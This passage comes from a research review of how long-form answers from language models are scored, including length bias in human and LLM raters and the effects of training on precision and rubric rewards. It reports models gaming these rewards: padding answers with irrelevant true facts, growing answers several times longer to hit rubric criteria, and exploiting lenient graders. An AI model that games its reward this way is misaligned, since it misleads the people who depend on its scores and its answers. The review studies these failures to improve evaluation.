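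This disagreement reflects the limits of the votes more than a flaw in claim precision. People who ask questions on Reddit usually can't tell which claims in an answer are false, and neither can many of the voters, so disagreeing with them is not a good reason to give up a measure of accuracy. Votes are a more reasonable standard for coherence, which readers can judge for themselves.

The negative weight on relevance is odd. Jahan and colleagues suggest that overly detailed answers get high marks for relevance but lose the vote. The negative weight could also be a statistical side effect. If complete and coherent answers also tend to score well on relevance, the regression may give completeness and coherence too much weight and compensate with a negative weight on relevance. The result is therefore not good evidence that people dislike relevant answers.

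Jahan and colleagues also looked at the pairs where an LLM judge and the voters disagreed. In 248 of GPT-4o's 419 disagreements, or 59%, GPT-4o chose the longer answer and the voters the shorter one. The shares were 57% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54% for Llama 4 Scout. This is consistent with GPT-4o and Gemini favouring length more than voters do. But random mistakes by GPT-4o would produce the same split if voters had preferred the shorter answer in 59% of all pairs, so how to interpret these shares depends on how often voters chose the shorter answer overall.

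Wu and Aji (2025) found that evaluators rated answers containing factual errors above answers that were too short. Such evaluators might well prefer kettle answer C, which has five mistakes, to answer A, which has none. Wu and Aji proposed scoring qualities such as accuracy separately instead of merging them into one verdict. This significantly improved evaluation by language models, especially on accuracy, but made no significant difference for crowd workers. Separate scores may not help raters who lack the knowledge or time to check the answers.

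Xian, Fan and Zhang (2025) also found mixed results in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, which compared automatic measures with people's ratings of the correctness and informativeness of 2,079 long answers. The length and style of an answer could bias the automatic scores, as could the type of question. Evaluating answers in finer detail reduced this bias for some measures, but not all.

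### Are human raters neutral about length?

Some of the clearest figures on human raters come from school essays, where human scores are plentiful. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) reports how language models scored essays from three public collections that already had human scores. ASAP 2.0 contains 24,728 persuasive essays by US students in grades 6 to 10, each with one overall score from 1 to 6. ELLIPSE and DREsS contain essays by people learning English, with separate scores for qualities such as grammar, cohesion and content. Expert raters scored the DREsS essays.

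On ASAP 2.0, human scores had a correlation of 0.71 with essay word count. For Llama 3.1 70B, the model that agreed best with the human raters, the correlation was 0.47. The human figure corresponds to roughly half a point on the six-point scale for every 100 extra words, given how much the essays varied.

Kucia and colleagues suggest that people tend to confuse length with quality, while the model follows the rubric's content criteria more strictly. But the raters may have had good reasons to score longer texts higher, since a 13-year-old who writes 500 words has probably developed an argument further than one who writes 200.

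There is a duller explanation, which is that the model is simply less accurate. Suppose the model's scores were copies of the human scores with random errors added. The errors would weaken every relationship the scores have, including the one with length. The correlation between the model's scores and length would then be:

r(model, length) = r(model, human) × r(human, length)

From the agreement figures that Kucia and colleagues report, the model's scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with the human scores on ASAP 2.0. A noisy copy would therefore have a correlation with length of about 0.6 × 0.71, or 0.43. The actual figure of 0.47 is slightly higher. The same rough calculation for the other two collections gives:

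| Collection | Human scores and length | Llama's scores and length | Expected from a noisy copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.47 | about 0.43 |
| DREsS | 0.37 | 0.39 | about 0.2 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.18 | 0.33 | about 0.1 |

On ELLIPSE, the model's scores correlated with length more strongly than the human raters' scores did, and on DREsS about equally. If the model had only copied the human scores with random errors, both correlations would be much lower, so it must have rewarded length, or something that goes with length, more than the human raters did. On ASAP 2.0, we can't tell whether the model was less influenced by length or just made more mistakes. The evidence that this model is more length-neutral than people is therefore weak. There is much stronger evidence that human scores can depend heavily on length, although it comes from student essays, not answers to questions.

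### Why agreement can't prove neutrality

If human scores correlate with length at 0.71, then the output of a program that only counts words correlates with human scores at 0.71 too. On ASAP 2.0, this program would agree with the human raters better than Llama 3.1 70B did. A measure can therefore agree with human raters without measuring quality or being length-neutral.

A measure that ignored length would be at a disadvantage in the same comparison. Word count has a correlation of 0.71 with the human scores, so a measure uncorrelated with word count can reach at most √(1 − 0.71²), or 0.70, which is no better than counting words. Choosing a measure because it agrees with such raters means choosing one that follows length about as much as they do. ConCISE's high agreement with people raised a similar doubt.

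Specialists may favor longer answers less than volunteers or crowd workers do, because they can tell which details matter. But the instructions for the legal experts' holistic grades stressed missing information, and none of the correlations with those grades accounts for answer length. So some of the agreement may come from experts and graders both giving higher marks to longer answers.

A length-matched comparison would help to separate agreement based on content from agreement based on length. Experts would compare pairs of answers to the same question that are about equally long but differ in content, and we would check how often each measure picks the answer they prefer. Suppose that experts choose the longer answer in 70% of ordinary pairs. A measure that only counts words would agree with them on 70% of those pairs but on 50% of matched pairs, which is no better than guessing. A measure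 that agrees with experts on 70% of ordinary pairs and 68% of matched pairs must depend on something other than length.

The Chain of Density experiment was close to this design, but its readers were four of the paper's authors, and they chose between news summaries. For medical or legal answers, the readers would have to be physicians or lawyers.

Some of this could be done without new expert judgments. The data that Jahan and colleagues collected already includes some, about 3,300 of them from Chatbot Arena, and researchers could group those pairs by difference in length and recalculate the agreement for each group. Two answers of equal length may also be closer in quality, which would make it harder for experts to choose between them. A fall in agreement on pairs of similar length would therefore count against a measure only if it were larger than the fall in agreement among the experts.

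## What happens when systems are optimised for these scores?

Systems optimised for these scores tend to raise them in the easiest way available. Training on rubrics usually makes answers longer, sometimes several times longer, and judges who don't see the rubric may then prefer the answers from before training. Training on precision is less predictable, because a model can raise its precision either by dropping doubtful claims or by adding safe but unnecessary ones.

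A measure can look neutral on ordinary answers because their writers weren't trying to exploit it. For example, repeating a trivial fact, such as that the subject of a biography is a human being, can inflate FActScore. Few real biographies do this, so the weakness hardly matters until a system is optimised for the score.

Reinforcement learning searches thoroughly for answers that raise the score. In GRPO, the method used in most of the experiments below, a model writes several answers to the same question, a reward function scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Only score differences between answers to the same question matter, and in those comparisons longer answers earned higher rubric scores. Training on rubric scores can therefore favour longer answers, even though Lin found that a wordy model and a terse one had equal average scores.

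Small differences in score can also have large effects, because many versions of GRPO divide each score's distance from the group average by the spread of scores within the group. Suppose four answers score 0.50 and four score 0.52 because they add a reminder to drink water. Training then favours the reminder as strongly as if the scores were 0.20 and 0.80.

The formulas suggest what each reward should do:

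| Reward | Cheap ways to raise it | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claim precision | Drop doubtful claims, or add obvious ones | Shorter answers, unless safe facts are easy to find |
| Key-point recall | Mention everything that might be on the list | Longer answers |
| Positive rubric criteria | The same, plus disclaimers | Longer answers |
| Information density | Stop after the most valuable content | Short, incomplete answers |

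### Training on precision

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to reason before answering questions that call for many facts. They first had the model write ten answers to each question, then trained it to imitate the one with the highest precision. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The formula predicts this pattern, although the change to a reasoning format may account for some of it.

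They then used reinforcement learning with a reward in three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, both counted by a faster version of VeriScore. W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards precision, the second, weighted by λ, rewards detail, and the third, weighted by μ, is meant to keep the answer relevant.

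These are the averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons with the untrained model's answers that GPT-4o decided in the trained model's favour:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
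| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | **54.4%** |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision-only run still made about 40 claims per answer, compared with 46 for the untrained model, even though the formula seems to favour very short answers. More of its claims were also supported. The length is a little surprising, because Chen and colleagues say in their introduction that rewarding factuality alone led to much shorter and less detailed answers.

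One possible reason is the 1 in the denominator, which is there to avoid dividing by zero. Because of it, a single true claim scores only 0.50, while ten score 0.91 and forty score 0.98. A model therefore gains little by stopping after one safe fact.

GPT-4o also preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained model's more often than not. Adding the reward for detail lowered the trained model's win rate further, even though precision and the number of supported claims both rose. Chen and colleagues found that the model was adding true but less relevant statements. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. A preference for length can't easily explain the low win rates, since the model rewarded for both precision and detail made more claims than the untrained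 model and still lost most often.

The relevance term largely fixed this. The paper's main model was rewarded only for precision and relevance, with the weight on detail, λ, set to zero. Its answers still became more detailed, with 23% more supported claims than the untrained model's and less than half as many unsupported ones. With the larger weight on detail, supported claims rose to 44.2, but the win rate fell below 50% again.

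These are good results for such a small model, but the evidence for them is entirely automatic. The training reward and the final measure of precision both used VeriScore, though in different implementations. The fix for irrelevance also relied on a holistic preference, the kind of judgement that itemised measures were meant to replace.

### Training on recall and rubrics

*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) used a recall-like reward outside question answering, to train a system that names the emotions it detects. The score ignores synonyms, so listing more words does not lower it and may produce another match. Training led to long lists of emotions, so *AffectGPT-RL* multiplied the reward by a penalty based on how many emotion words the system predicted and how many were in the correct answer.

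*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B using rubric scores as the reward. A language model wrote criteria for each question, usually from a reference answer, and labelled them essential, important, optional or pitfalls to avoid. GPT-4o-mini then graded Qwen's answers. In one version, GPT-4o-mini marked each criterion separately and a program added up the weighted marks. In the other, it read the whole rubric and gave a single mark out of ten.

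The second version worked better overall. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training, it scored 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for a model whose judge was given only a reference answer and 23.9% for one whose judge was given neither a reference answer nor a rubric. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so some of this gain could come from covering more criteria without answering better. But rubric training also improved accuracy on a multiple-choice science test, where length earns no credit, so the model probably learned more than how to cover criteria.

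Removing the pitfalls from the training rubrics left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes a rubric should name. HealthBench may also be a poor test of the effect, since criteria that require something to be absent carry less than a quarter of the benchmark's total weight.

Mahmoud and colleagues had judges compare answers from before and after rubric training, both with the rubric and without it. During training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Three stronger models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the untrained version on 78.4%. Their ratings, out of 7, show what changed:

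| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These ratings aren't neutral either. The judges had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which must have lowered the trained model's ratings. That seems reasonable for medical advice, but judges with different instructions might have found a smaller decline.

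A lenient grader made the problem worse. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long when GPT-4o-mini provided the reward, compared with 2.8 times with GPT-OSS-120B. Early in training, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. A grader that makes tolerable mistakes on ordinary answers may therefore become much less reliable once a model has learned what the grader accepts.

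### Is length the problem?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that adding up the criteria does more harm than the extra length. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and used HealthBench to measure coverage, the score on each conversation's own criteria, and appropriateness, the score on physician-consensus criteria not used in training. Ordinary rubric training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

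The answers became about four times as long. The trained model replied to "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which requires that the answer not bury its advice to seek care.

The study also tested the reward directly, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recording how the score changed:

| Edit | Change in score (points) |
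|---|---|
| Paraphrase the answer | about +1 |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Add correct, relevant material that no criterion asks for | +22.7 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

The third edit is very close to the surplus test, and the rubric fails it badly. If no criterion required the material, the extra points must come from criteria it met by accident or from credit the judge shouldn't have given. Deleting the most important advice changed the score no more than paraphrasing did.

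The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. A reminder to drink water then can't make up for a missing referral in the same group. These are the results for several rewards:

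| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | **54.1** | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum of criteria, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | **35.0** |

Cutting the answers by 42% barely helped. This isn't decisive by itself, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. But ProRubric's answers were longer than the shortened ones, averaging about 9,800 characters, and were more appropriate. The content of the extra text seems to matter more than its length.

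A single overall score from a judge given the rubric did about as well as ProRubric, which fits what Gunjal and colleagues found. A rubric may be most useful in training as a guide to the judge's overall score. However, none of the rewards in the table brought appropriateness close to the untrained model's level.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned both scores, so clinicians might see the decline differently. The harm from training also varies by subject. In medicine, two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of pairs. In creative and other writing, both preferred the trained model almost every time. In science, one preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%.

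Rubric training doesn't have to make answers much longer. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) bases its reward on a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates how difficult each test item is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. The table compares changes in length under ordinary rubric rewards and under the alternative that each study proposed:

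| Study | Ordinary rubric reward | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | about +300% | about +230% |
| *Item Response Theory*, Qwen3.5-2B | +134% | +22% |
| *Item Response Theory*, Llama-3.1-8B | +18% | +5% |
| *Health-SCORE* | −38% | −47% |

For Qwen3.5-2B, the average scores on HealthBench and a set of research questions differed by only 0.1 points between the two rewards. Most of the extra length under the ordinary reward therefore seems not to have improved the answers, even as measured by the rubric. *Health-SCORE* reports that answers became shorter even under rubrics written by people, but cautions that a shorter answer can still exploit a rubric.

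### Adding a length penalty

A length penalty in the reward can stop answers from growing. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to reason about sound. Without the penalty, the model's responses grew until training became unstable. Adding it kept their length roughly constant. With an ordinary reward for the right outcome instead, responses shrank almost to nothing.

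But a length penalty can also remove reasoning the model needs. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) penalised long reasoning, not long answers, during rubric training. The penalty began at 8,000 tokens and cancelled the whole reward beyond 16,000. The model then scored 20.9 on CL-bench, the paper's main test, compared with 24.6 after the same training without a penalty and 22.8 before any of this training. Its reasoning ended up averaging about 4,000 tokens, half the length at which the penalty began, so the model seems to have cut far more than it had to.

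### Shorter answers, by prompt

Developers can optimise for a length penalty without any training, as the company TietAI did with its diagnostic system, MDIA. According to the company's own report, *MDIA*, length rules cut the system's average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters and raised its HealthBench Professional score from 0.6166 to 0.6272, with GPT-5.4 as the grader.

The report says that the benchmark's grading applies OpenAI's length adjustment. If both scores include it, we can work out the unadjusted ones:

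| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 0.617 | 0.627 | +0.011 |
| Length penalty | 0.070 | 0.023 | −0.047 |
| Unadjusted score | 0.687 | 0.650 | −0.036 |

On this reading, the shorter answers met fewer of the physicians' criteria, and the score rose only because the length penalty fell by more than the points lost on those criteria. The longer version would score higher if the penalty were below about 1.14 points per 500 characters on a 100-point scale, instead of OpenAI's 1.47.

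A second grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the longer version higher. In the report's table of versions, the score it gave fell from 0.6771 to 0.6585 after the change. A footnote reverses the two numbers and reports an increase, but the main text describes a "split result", which agrees with the table.

Even the gain under GPT-5.4 is uncertain. It is less than half of 0.023, the report's estimate of sampling error for a single score, although the error could be smaller when comparing scores on the same conversations. The developers also chose the target length after seeing which lengths scored best on these 525 conversations, so the change might help less on new ones.

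A density score would have rewarded the change much more. The unadjusted score falls, but the unadjusted score per 1,000 characters rises by about half, from 0.16 to 0.23.

The rules protected essentials such as drug doses, so the lost points may have come from details that a busy clinician wouldn't need. But they may also have come from advice that mattered to a particular patient. Clinicians would have to compare the long and short answers to the same questions to find out.
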